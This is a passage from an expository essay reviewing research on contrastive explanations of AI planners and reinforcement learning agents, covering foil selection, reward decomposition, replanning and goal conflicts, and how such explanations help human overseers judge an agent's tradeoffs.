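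The guarantees for these tests assume that the robot always chooses what is best under a weighted sum, and that the human and the robot describe trajectories with the same features. The second assumption is hard to meet for intrusiveness. Sukkerd and colleagues assign penalties to different degrees of intrusion, but they don't think the sum of these penalties would mean anything to a user, so their explanation instead reports counts, such as non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2. These counts are easier to understand, but an overseer who wants to calculate limits also needs the penalties, or has to treat each degree of intrusion as a separate objective with its own unknown rate.

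### How different a foil has to be

Before the system can look for a foil, the designer must choose the minimum improvement it should offer. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that if this minimum is very small, the foil may be so similar to the chosen plan that comparing them teaches the user little. They suggest using a larger minimum as a soft constraint, so that the search penalizes foils that fall short but can still return one. If the designer asks for a 5-minute improvement and the best available is 4 minutes, the user still sees that foil. They leave the choice of minimum and penalty to later work, and mention that the minimum could come from a user's question.

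The setting also affects how much an overseer learns about the exchange rate. Recall the van that chose the ring road, at 26 minutes and 4 expected collisions per 10,000 trips. The alternatives included the town centre, at 20 minutes and 9 collisions, and a fourth route, at 24 minutes and 8 collisions, that no weights would select. Add a motorway that takes 18 minutes and has 14 expected collisions. The foil that the search returns depends on the minimum improvement in travel time:

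| Minimum improvement (minutes) | Foil | Minutes saved | Collisions added | Lower limit on the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fourth route | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Town centre | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | Motorway | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |

The most informative foil is the one that saves the most time per extra collision, and here it falls between the foils most similar to the chosen route and those most different from it. An overseer can't tell in advance which setting will find it, so it makes sense to ask for foils at several settings. This takes only more computing time, and it makes it harder for whoever controls the setting to show only foils that are easy to reject.

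Having three objectives creates another problem, which changing the minimum may not solve. When the system looks for a faster route, it still uses the robot's own weights to trade off collisions against intrusiveness. Suppose two routes would each save 4 minutes, one by adding 0.2 expected collisions and the other by passing three private offices. If the robot weights intrusiveness heavily, the system will show the user the first route. A user who doesn't mind disturbing people might prefer the second route to both the first and the robot's own, but may never see it. So the explanation can omit a plan the user would prefer because the robot's priorities differ from theirs. An overseer could reduce this risk by having the system search under other weights too, including the overseer's own if they can state them.

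### Whether the explanations helped people judge the robot

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers gave each participant a dollar price for each objective, such as $1 per second of travel time, and asked them to treat these prices as their own priorities. For each of three delivery problems, participants saw the robot's plan and judged whether it was the best available at those prices. The plan was the best in half of the problems, while in the other half the robot had used different weights and a better plan existed.

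Everyone saw the route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. A randomly chosen half also saw one to three routes the robot had rejected, with an explanation of why. The study recruited 106 people and excluded 7 who gave unreasonable answers to a cost calculation or to a deliberately easy problem. That left 297 answers from 49 people who saw no explanations and 50 who did.

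The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. The odds were also lower, at 0.36 times as high, when the robot's weights did not match the participant's prices. The paper's discussion describes the first result as being "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but this is a mistake. Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so they can rise a lot while the probability rises much less. The regression coefficients (0.75 for the baseline, +1.34 for explanations and −1.01 for mismatched weights) give these probabilities for a typical participant and problem:

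| | Robot's weights match | Robot's weights don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 68% | 44% |
| With explanation | 89% | 75% |

So correct judgements were about 1.3 times as likely with the explanations when the weights matched, and about 1.7 times as likely when they did not. They could not have been 3.8 times as likely, because the lowest starting point was 44%, and 3.8 times that is more than 100%. The improvement is still large. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, the chance of recognising a mismatch would rise from 44% to about 61%.

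The mismatches matter most to an overseer, and without explanations people did slightly worse than chance on them. Garlan reports that participants who saw no explanation tended to agree with the robot. They didn't notice that they were struggling, and their confidence was about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 whether or not the weights matched. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42, but people who saw them still misjudged about a quarter of the mismatches.

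It's less clear why the explanations worked. A participant with a calculator and a list of prices can work out the cost of the robot's plan and of each foil, and answer "no" if a foil is cheaper, without understanding the robot's weights or reading the sentence about what was not worth it. The foils may have helped mainly by giving participants good candidates for a better plan, which the other group would have had to find on the map. A third group that saw the same foils without the explanatory text could have separated these effects, but the study did not include one.

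The set-up also removed several problems that an overseer would normally face. Participants had no reason to doubt the forecasts, and every explanation was faithful, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a false one. Participants also received their priorities in dollars, whereas a building manager may know only vaguely how to compare a collision with a delay, and would have to settle that before doing any sums.

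### Later studies of people and alternatives

Wohlrab and colleagues studied people who set the weights themselves. They first gave seven people a small map and a set of weights, and asked them to find the best route on paper. None could satisfactorily explain why a route was best unless only one objective counted. Seven people, four of them from the first group, then used a dashboard that let them adjust the weights with sliders and showed the best route overall and the best route for each objective alone. All seven found comparing the routes helpful, and four found the written contrastive explanation helpful. This fits the suspicion that much of the explanation's benefit comes from the foils, but Wohlrab and colleagues call the study a pilot, and it had no control group.

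Other work suggests that systems can help by proposing foils, because people often don't think of them. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a paper on AI agents that analyse data, participants rarely thought of specific alternative analyses when asked what they would try next. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users question a planner about goals that can't all be met, such as cooking dinner and taking the children to an evening match. In the pilot, members of the public struggled to come up with questions and asked only a narrow range, so the final system suggests some.

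But alternatives also take effort to think about, and participants in *Agentic Path Maps* reported a higher mental load after seeing them. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports the least favourable result for contrastive explanation. Participants memorised a simple rule for moving through a maze, then predicted the moves of an agent that followed a different rule. Some explanations described the agent's policy in full, while others described only where it differed from the memorised rule and noted that it was otherwise the same. The full descriptions generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and did no worse when they were longer.

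This doesn't directly contradict the delivery robot study. The maze agent had no conflicting objectives, and Narayanan and colleagues asked people to predict what it would do, not to judge whether it had made the right tradeoff. Their participants also had to remember the foil, whereas the delivery robot displays its foils with their figures. That seems a good reason to show people only a few foils and keep the figures visible. An overseer who wants tight limits on the weights would still collect many more comparisons and have a computer handle the inequalities.

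## A learned agent whose reward is split into named parts

The delivery robot planned with a model supplied by its designers. Many agents have no such model and learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. One common type of agent estimates a value for each action, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest value.

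A single number doesn't explain much. If a car in a racing game swerves, its values don't show whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, take advantage of the fact that designers usually build a reward by adding up several terms. Their agent learns a separate value for each named term. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in situation *s*, and there are *n* parts, then

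*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*).

The agent still chooses by the total, but subtracting one action's parts from another's now gives a list of gains and losses.

Suppose the van learned its routes with a penalty of 1 point per minute and 20,000 points per collision. This is the same exchange rate of 2 as before, because one collision in 10,000 trips costs an average of 2 points per trip. At a junction where it can't turn back later, its values might be:

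| Part | Ring road | Town centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −26 | −20 | −6 |
| Collisions | −8 | −18 | +10 |
| Total | −34 | −38 | +4 |

The delivery robot's answers only put limits on its exchange rate. Here, an overseer who knows that the 10 points stand for five collisions per 10,000 trips, and the 6 points for six minutes, can work out that the rate is exactly 2. The designers could also have disclosed that rate, since they wrote the reward. What they can't look up is what the van has learned to expect, and the parts show this. A collision value of −8 means that the van expects 0.0004 collisions on the ring road. (In practice, most agents also give later rewards slightly less weight, which complicates the conversion.)

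### The fewest reasons that settle a choice

The reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has over ten parts, including kills, deaths and net worth. To avoid listing every part, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of the fewest gains that outweigh all the losses and the fewest losses needed to make every one of those gains necessary.

Suppose a drone prefers one route to another because it gains 5 points on safety, 3 on noise and 1 on battery use, although it loses 6 on time. The explanation takes four steps:

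1. Add up the losses, which gives 6.
2. Add gains, largest first, until they exceed 6. Safety alone gives 5, and safety plus noise gives 8, so these two are the critical gains.
3. Remove the smaller of these gains, which leaves 5.
4. Add losses, largest first, until they exceed 5. The loss on time is enough by itself, so it is the critical loss.

The explanation for the drone's choice would be that safety and noise together outweighed time. It omits battery use because the route would have scored higher even without that advantage. If the preferred action is better on every part of the reward, there is no conflict, and Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both lists empty.

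This is one possible answer to Lipton's question about differences that work against each other. His condition let Lewis cite Monash's invitation without mentioning that Oxford would have paid more. Under the new rule, Lewis would have to cite enough of Monash's advantages to outweigh all of Oxford's, and he would have to mention the salary if it was Oxford's main advantage. Giving the size of each advantage also shows how close the decision was.

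However, the rule can leave out losses an overseer cares about. Suppose the drone's loss of 6 consists of 5.5 for time and 0.5 for flying over private gardens. The loss on time still exceeds 5 by itself, so the explanation doesn't mention the gardens. The size of a loss depends on the weight the designers gave it, so a consideration they badly underweighted is especially likely to be omitted. An overseer should therefore ask for the full list as well.

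The short list also depends on how someone divided the reward. If the drone's designers had split safety into 2.5 points for people and 2.5 for buildings, noise would have become the largest gain. *TalkToAgent* (2025) prompts a language model to divide a controller's reward code into named components. An overseer can check that the old and new code give the same totals on the same events, but this doesn't show that the names fit the components.

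### Whether the parts add up and come true

An overseer with access to the agent's values can add up the parts for each action and check whether the agent took the action with the highest total. If it didn't, something else affected the choice, such as a random move or a part missing from the list. For example, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses a training method that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, so it has to count this bonus as an extra part. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that some methods train the policy directly on results, which weakens the link between the value estimates and the actions.

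The sum can be right even when the parts are badly wrong. To update its estimate for one part, an agent adds the reward it just received for that part to what it expects later, so it has to assume something about its next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three methods:

| Method | Next action assumed | Resulting estimates |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | Best for that part alone | Each part describes a different imaginary policy |
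| drSARSA | The one taken in training, including random experiments | The parts describe the agent as it behaved in training |
| drQ | Best for all parts together | The parts describe the policy the agent will follow |

drQ's parts provably converge to the correct values if the agent stores each value in a table and keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in a small grid game where the true values could be calculated, the neural network versions of drQ and drSARSA came very close to them.

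HRA did not. In one square of the grid, the agent could step up to collect treasure and end the game, but it walked into a wall until time ran out. Staying in the game looked better than ending it because the estimate for gold was calculated as if the agent would get some gold later, and the estimate for treasure as if it would then come back for the treasure. The agent never collected either. An explanation based on these estimates would be faithful, because the agent did choose by adding them up, but they wrongly predicted what it would do.

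An overseer has to compare forecasts with results to find this kind of error. MacGlashan and colleagues did so in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Most forecasts matched the results well, but the one for the landing bonus stopped changing after touchdown when it should have kept rising. The simulator gave the bonus many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations didn't change during that time, so the forecast couldn't reflect how soon the bonus would come. The forecast improved after the researchers added a measure of how long the craft had been still.

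Some errors are visible without waiting for results. A part that contains only penalties should never have a positive value, yet Juozapaitis and colleagues found very large positive values in their HRA lander, an error that a single total would probably have hidden. They traced it to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the neural network. The optimiser had produced small positive values early on, and later updates amplified them.

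Accurate parts can also show that an agent behaves well for unexpected reasons. The reward in Lunar Lander includes shaping rewards, extra points that guide learning, such as those for slowing down or approaching the pad. Near the ground, the drQ lander's choices depended almost entirely on these shaping rewards, though one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there. The lander landed safely, but an overseer might still want to know how it would behave where slowing down and approaching the pad did not prevent a crash.

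Normal operation only tests the agent's forecasts for the action it took. To test its forecasts for the foil, someone has to make the agent take that action, preferably many times in a simulator, since the forecasts are averages.

### What non-experts learned from the parts

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested these explanations on 124 people at Oregon State University who were not computer science majors and had not taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and chose which of four objects to attack. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

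The researchers randomly assigned each session one of four displays: bars showing the six parts of the agent's value for each possible target, saliency maps highlighting the features of the game that most affect the agent's estimates, both, or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions against four basic ideas worth 25 points each, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

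People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Judging from the published variance figures, the gap was about 23 points. Neither explanation alone significantly improved scores over no explanation. But people who saw the bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher as a group than people who didn't (p = 0.012).

The bars also revealed a mistake in the agent's forecasts. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies, although after training it seemed to attack allies only when it had no other target. It had learned with drSARSA, so its forecasts still included the random attacks it made in training. Only eight participants noticed the mistake. All eight had seen the bars, but about 50 others who saw them didn't mention it. An overseer would do better to have a computer compare forecasts with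 results than to rely on people to spot such errors.

It is less clear that the bars helped people predict the agent's choices. They seemed to help at three decisions involving an enemy tank, which the agent ignored unless it was the only enemy. At another decision, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong. The longer report of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds that people who saw bars found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps. The screen showed 24 bars, six for each target. A minimal sufficient explanation would have been shorter, but the study didn't test one.

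Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found clearer benefits when they asked people to identify an agent's priorities. The bars helped in both of their studies, one with 127 people on a highway driving game and one with 159 people on Pacman. In the driving study, one agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars answered 44% or 55% of the questions about this agent's priorities correctly, depending on which moments of driving they saw, compared with 18% or 26% for people without bars.

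These results are encouraging, but Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars. In Pacman, they worked out the correct answers partly from the values the bars displayed. They also showed bars only for the action the agent chose, so there was no foil. A large bar does little to explain a choice if the other actions have an equally large one. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a part's influence by how much the agent's preferred action would shift without it. The agents in both games also learned with HRA, whose forecasts can be wrong. In the driving game, the three bars covered speed, lane changes and keeping right, but the penalty for crashing, which is probably the part an overseer would most want to see, had no bar.

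### Beyond a single action

A value describes what happens if the agent takes one action and then follows its own policy, so the foil can be quite different from the one the overseer had in mind. Suppose the van can turn towards the town centre and then rejoin the ring road, losing one minute. After the wrong turn, its policy would take it back to the ring road, because a total of −35 is better than −38. If the overseer asks why it didn't turn towards the town centre, the parts will show that staying on the ring road saves one minute and makes almost no difference to collisions. This correctly compares the two turns, but it doesn't show the tradeoff between the two roads.

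In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) made a driving agent take its second-best action once, let it drive on for seven steps, and showed people both this outcome and the original one on video. At some of the moments they considered using, the agent returned to its original path, so the two outcomes were almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of just one.

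When the outcomes did differ, the videos worked well alongside the bars. In a study of 115 people, those who saw both identified 64% of the agents' priorities correctly, compared with 45% for bars alone, 42% for videos alone and 31% for neither. A second study found similar results, although just over half of its participants ranked the combination last. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists five other works that combine the parts of a reward with another kind of explanation.

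The parts also can't show what the agent would do under different priorities. An overseer could multiply the van's collision values by 5 and see which action then scored highest, but the values would still assume that the van follows its old policy after that first action. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, a van that learned with the new weights might behave differently throughout.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, explain longer stretches of behaviour. They record a trained agent that accepts a weight for each of two objectives, using a given pair of weights. They cut the recordings into 20-step segments and automatically group similar ones. Then they train one copy of the agent on all the segments and further copies that each leave out one group. If leaving out a group makes a copy better on one objective and worse on the other than the copy trained on all the segments,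 the behaviour in that group probably contributes to the agent's tradeoff between them.

In one test, a simulated two-legged robot had equal weights on speed and saving energy. Leaving out one group of segments raised its speed score by 34% and lowered its energy-saving score by 15%. Video showed that these segments consisted of small, slow hops. Leaving out a group of long strides had the opposite effect, with speed down 29% and energy saving up 11%. (The paper's discussion reverses the result for the hops, but its table and videos agree.)

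These are measured results, so an overseer doesn't have to trust the agent's forecasts. The comparison is between agents that exist, as in Miller's bi-factual questions. But these agents are copies of the original robot, and even the copy trained on all the segments scored 10% lower on speed than the original. In a swimming task with equal weights, the gap was 23%. Small differences between copies therefore mean little, especially as the tables give no margins of error. Leaving out a group can also hurt both objectives simply because the copy has less to learn from. *TREX* can show that small hops save energy, but it doesn't explain why the robot hopped at a particular moment when it could have taken a long stride.

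## A planner made to follow the overseer's alternative

An agent that plans ahead can answer a question about one of its actions by making a second plan that includes the overseer's alternative. Unlike the delivery robot, which searched for its own foil, this agent gets its foil from the overseer, so it can't make its plan look good by choosing a terrible alternative. But overseers usually name only one action, so the planner has to work out the rest of the alternative plan.

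Fox, Long and Magazzeni's 2017 roadmap for explainable planning listed questions that a planner should be able to answer, including why it didn't do what the user would have done. To answer this question, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, let the user swap one action for another and then had the planner plan again. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, extended the method to seven types of question. To find out what people ask, they showed 15 participants three plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and 151 fitted one of the seven types.

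### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues use the example of a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. The robots have to move pallet 1 from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. One of the robots must set up a shelf before a pallet can go on it, and a robot can't do this while carrying a pallet. Only one robot fits at each shelf. In the original plan, Tom goes ahead to set up shelves 6 and 1 while Jerry carries both pallets, and the job takes 20 minutes.

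Tom reaches shelf 6 after three minutes, and pallet 2 is right there. A user might therefore ask why Tom doesn't load it. The system answers in four steps:

1. Add a fact to the planner's model that becomes true only when Tom loads pallet 2 at shelf 6.
2. Make this fact one of the goals.
3. Run the same planner on the changed model.
4. Check that the new plan is valid in the original model, and show the two plans side by side.

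In the new plan, Tom sets up both shelves, goes back for pallet 2 and carries it to shelf 1. Jerry has to wait for Tom to leave shelf 6 before delivering pallet 1. Having Tom load the pallet adds 3.5 minutes to the job, which takes 23.5 minutes in total.

The system can also forbid an action. For example, Tom drives on to shelf 2 after setting up the last shelf, which looks like a waste of time. But a plan without this trip also takes 23.5 minutes, because Tom would block shelf 1 when Jerry needs to deliver a pallet there.

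Like the delivery robot, the planner may never have considered the foil before someone asked about it. As Krarup and colleagues acknowledge, these answers therefore justify the original plan by its results but don't describe how the planner found it.

### One action, many plans

Many different plans have Tom loading pallet 2, and the answer depends on which of them the planner uses for the comparison. Krarup and colleagues give several results for the same warehouse:

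| Foil | Extra instruction | Duration (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original plan) | None | 20.0 |
| Tom loads pallet 2 | At any time | 23.5 |
| Tom loads pallet 2 | On reaching shelf 6, instead of setting it up | No plan exists |
| Tom sets up shelf 4 | At any time | 23.0 |
| Tom sets up shelf 4 | In a way that helps to achieve a goal | 29.0 |

If Tom loads the pallet as soon as he reaches shelf 6, both robots are carrying pallets and no shelf is ready. They can't put the pallets down or set up a shelf, so they can never finish. A user who asks why Tom didn't load pallet 2 could therefore hear that it would take 3.5 minutes longer or that it is impossible, and both answers would be correct.

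The robots don't need shelf 4. When the user asks why Tom didn't set it up, the planner sends him to do it and then carries on as before. Krarup and colleagues thought users might find this pointless, so they wrote a stricter constraint requiring the action to contribute to a goal. The planner then had Tom put pallet 1 down on shelf 4, pick it up again and take it to shelf 6. This plan satisfies the constraint because Tom could not have put the pallet on shelf 4 without setting up the shelf, but the detour is still pointless.

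In a delivery problem from Borgo and colleagues, the planner's way of completing the foil can reverse the verdict. Two packages have to go from one depot to different places. Two trucks and one driver are at the depot, but the second driver is a 60-unit walk away. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve and asks why both packages don't go in the same truck. Borgo and colleagues don't give the original plan's finishing time for this version of the problem, but adding the walk to their two-truck plan gives about 124 units. They complete the foil in two ways:

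| Plan | Finishing time | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with two trucks | About 124 | |
| One truck, keeping the steps before the user's action | 186 | 62 later |
| One truck, replanning the steps before and after it | 104 | 20 earlier |

The first completion is slow because it includes a wait for the second driver, who isn't needed. It also includes an unexplained pause of 20 units, but would finish well after the original even without the pause. In the second completion, the driver at the depot leaves at once. A user who saw only the first completion would conclude that using one truck was a bad idea, although it was faster.

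Borgo and colleagues also tried a simpler constraint in a version where both drivers start at the depot. They required the planner to load package 1 into the first truck at some point. It did, but it moved package 2 to the second truck, so the plan still used both. The user wanted a spare truck and would have done better to forbid the use of the second truck. In this version, using one truck takes 104 units of time instead of 62, and the user can decide whether a spare truck is worth the extra 42. We can't infer how the planner values a spare truck from its choice to use two, because its only objective was to save time.

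The planner's priorities can also affect which completion the user sees. Suppose a new bridge gives the van two more routes. The van's planner allows up to two minutes of delay for each collision prevented per 10,000 trips, but the council would accept up to five.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Total at the van's rate | Total at the council's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 26 | 4 | 34 | 46 |
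| Bridge and high street | 23 | 6 | 35 | 53 |
| Bridge and river road | 33 | 2 | 37 | 43 |

If the council asks why the van didn't use the bridge, the van completes the foil with the high street, which has the lower total at the van's own rate. The council works out its own totals and agrees that the ring road is better than the high street, but it would prefer the river road to both. It could find the river road by adding a second constraint, such as a limit of three expected collisions, or by having the planner complete the foil with the council's weights. Krarup and colleagues let users add constraints one at a time for this kind of reason, and note that enough constraints can single out any valid plan.

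### Plans the planner missed

When the delivery robot rejected a route, an overseer could work out limits on its exchange rate, because its planner always found the best plan under its weights. Planners for harder problems often return the best plan they can find in the time available. If such a planner didn't choose a particular plan, it may never have found it, in which case the overseer can't use that plan to work out limits on the planner's weights.

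Krarup and colleagues tested this with 840 automatically generated questions about standard planning problems. On the harder problems, many of the new plans were better than the originals, and the largest improvement cut a plan's duration from about 256 to 171. Adding a constraint can only remove options, so it can't improve on an optimal plan. An overseer who finds a better plan this way has therefore shown that the original wasn't the best available, even by the agent's own objective.

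The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. This doesn't prove that no plan existed, so an answer should distinguish an impossible alternative from one for which the planner ran out of time.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a nurse scheduling system that blurs this distinction. The system tries to minimise penalty points, with 3 for each broken preference and 5 plus the number of missing nurses for each understaffed shift. In one example, a user asks why Howard was not on the day shift on 8 February. The system adds a constraint that puts him on that shift, then searches for a new schedule. When the solver stalls, the system stops it and takes the latest schedule found, in which Yanni has to work a night shift although she prefers days.

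The system then tells the user that if Howard worked the day shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies". A search that stopped early can't establish this, and a single schedule with no violations would disprove it. Merhout and Inclezan point out that the choice of Yanni was also arbitrary, and the explanation ends with a note that other schedules might break other policies. They showed the explanation to 12 people, five of whom wanted more information. One participant suggested replacing the note with all the reasons for the decision.

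Howard's case also doesn't test the most important tradeoff in the schedule. The penalty is 6 points for leaving a shift one nurse short and 9 for breaking three preferences, so the system would leave the shift short to avoid breaking the preferences. A hospital manager might well object to that. To discover it by asking questions, the manager would need a foil in which full staffing requires breaking several preferences.

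### What users thought of the comparisons

Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to use their system to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other half saw them without highlighting. The group with highlighting asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 in the other group. Median satisfaction with the explanations was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without.

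Krarup and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.0000001 for this difference, but that figure is consistent with a test that treats the 160 ratings as independent, even though they came from only 20 people. The study measured whether people felt satisfied, not whether they understood the plan. Some participants wanted more than a second plan, including one who expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

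Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, use the person's foil to find a reason of this kind. Their system searches a causal model of the robot's control program for a change in the situation that would have made the robot choose the foil, instead of forcing the robot to carry it out. For example, a caregiver might ask why a robot ended a memory exercise rather than repeating the sequence of symbols. The answer could be that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. An overseer can test this by running the same program with the level set to 0.7.

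### Goals that cannot all be met

Planners can also answer some questions without choosing a completion. In *A new approach to plan-space explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues consider tasks with more goals than any plan can achieve. If a user asks why a plan doesn't achieve some further goal, their method lists the goals the plan would have to drop to achieve it.

To prepare these answers, the system finds every minimal conflict, which is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest possible. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, give an example with two trucks, limited fuel and 11 goals. One of its ten minimal conflicts contains these four:

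- Package 3 reaches the orange house.
- Package 4 reaches the packing station.
- Packages 2 and 3 travel in the same truck.
- The blue truck visits the café.

Suppose a plan achieves the first three goals, and a user asks why the blue truck doesn't visit the café. The answer is that the goals conflict, so a plan that included the visit would have to drop at least one of the other three.

The answer holds for every plan that sends the blue truck to the café. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, contrasts this with replanning, which compares the original plan with just one alternative. This generality also makes a false answer easy to refute, since an overseer needs only one plan that achieves all four goals. But a conflict shows which goals can't be achieved together, not what the agent prefers, such as how much more important the café would have to be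 before the agent dropped one of the other goals. The goals are also all-or-nothing, so if one of them is to arrive by six o'clock, being a minute late counts the same as being two hours late.

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested these answers on three tasks, with 100 people on each. Participants had up to 30 minutes to choose goals for a parent's afternoon, a parcel delivery or a Mars rover. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and people with higher scores could earn a bonus. Half of the participants could ask why a plan missed a goal, or why no plan existed.

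People who could ask questions scored higher on average on all three tasks. The difference was statistically significant throughout the parent's afternoon task and from 15 minutes onwards in the delivery task. It was not significant on the rover task, where people without explanations eventually almost caught up (p = 0.88 after 30 minutes). The rover task had 102 minimal conflicts, compared with 25 and 37 for the others, and people who had used the tool before did better on that task. The researchers excluded anyone in the explanation group who asked no questions, but couldn't apply the same filter to the group without explanations. If people who ask nothing tend to make less effort, excluding them exaggerated the benefit of explanations.

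More recently, Fouilhé and colleagues put a language model between the user and a system that finds conflicts. The language model translates typed questions into formal ones and the formal answers into ordinary English, while a conventional planner still makes the plans. In a study of 131 people, those who used the language model averaged 20.8 points out of 27, compared with 20.5 for those who chose questions from a fixed list and got template answers. The difference was not significant, although people found the language model's explanations more helpful.

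Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly selected questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the other nine, it failed to consult the conflict finder before answering. They did not measure whether its final wording matched the computed answers. The model also had to select which conflicts to mention, because the task's 19 goals produced 224 minimal conflicts. Even an accurate summary could leave out the conflict that an overseer cares about most, so the overseer should be able to see the formal question and the full answer. If a language model also made the plans, it might not apply the same priorities to the foil as to the original plan.

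### Foils that rest on a false belief

Sometimes people ask for an alternative because they are wrong about what is possible. Suppose the warehouse user believes that robots can set up shelves while carrying pallets. If that were true, Tom could load pallet 2 as soon as he reached shelf 6 and set up shelf 1 on arrival, and the whole job would take well under 20 minutes. The user's question is sensible given this belief, but a new plan that takes 23.5 minutes won't explain why the belief is wrong. The user needs to be told that robots can't set up shelves while carrying pallets.

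Researchers call this approach model reconciliation. The explainer compares the person's model of the task with the planner's and points out the differences that led the person to expect a different plan. It doesn't need to correct mistakes that are irrelevant to the question, such as a wrong distance between two shelves that neither plan uses.

Krarup and colleagues explain that the 2017 work on model reconciliation by Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the planner has or learns the person's model. Krarup and colleagues' own method doesn't require this, but it can leave the person's false belief uncorrected. A simple remedy is to ask users what result they expect. If a user expects the job to take less than 20 minutes and the planner's version takes 23.5, the user probably has different rules in mind as well as a different plan.

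Such disagreements seem to be common. In the study with three tasks, Eifler and colleagues asked participants who had received no explanations what they would have liked the system to explain. About 14% of the answers concerned the rules of the task, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came, which a list of conflicting goals doesn't explain.

The overseer may also be right and the planner wrong, for example if someone upgraded the robots without updating the planner's model. Replanning can't reveal this, because the system checks the new plan against the same model. To find out, the overseer has to give a robot a pallet and see whether it can set up a shelf.

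## Why-questions that leave the alternative unstated

The warehouse planner had a foil to work with because the user supplied one. People often leave it out. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to book business trips, and a manager asks, "Why did you book this flight?" The manager could have any of these alternatives in mind:

| Foil | A true answer | Tradeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper flight | It cost $120 less but took two hours longer | Money against time |
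| An earlier flight | It left at 5:40 in the morning | Arrival time against sleep |
| The train | It takes 11 hours | Emissions against time |
| Asking the traveller first | The fare was about to expire | Price against the traveller's say in the matter |

If the manager is annoyed that the agent didn't ask the traveller, a comparison of fares would be true but irrelevant, like Willie Sutton's reply to the priest. It would explain a different tradeoff from the one the manager was complaining about.

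### How people work out the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people guess what a why-question means. They wrote five short scenarios in three versions each, and had 200 people read all 15. Each person answered one of four questions about every scenario, choosing from three options:

- What did someone who asked "why?" about the event mean?
- What could happen next? (This group didn't know what had happened.)
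- Which alternative is closest to what happened?
- What could have happened instead?

Answers to the first question show which foil people attribute to the asker. The other three questions test possible ways of arriving at it. For each of the 45 options, the researchers compared the percentages of people who chose it in the different groups:

| Possible basis for the foil | Correlation with the foil people chose | Variation explained |
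|---|---|---|
| Expectation beforehand | 0.58 | 33% |
| Closeness to what happened | 0.62 | 37% |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 | 67% |

Hindsight seems to matter because people learn something from the event itself. In one version of a scenario, Frank wants the room cooler, and the air conditioning would work better than an open window. Someone predicting what happens next might expect Frank to act. But someone who learns that Sally opened the window would more naturally wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning than why Frank didn't act. This refines Miller's point that the foil is usually what the asker expected. A booking agent should consider what the manager now thinks it could have booked, not just what the manager would have predicted.

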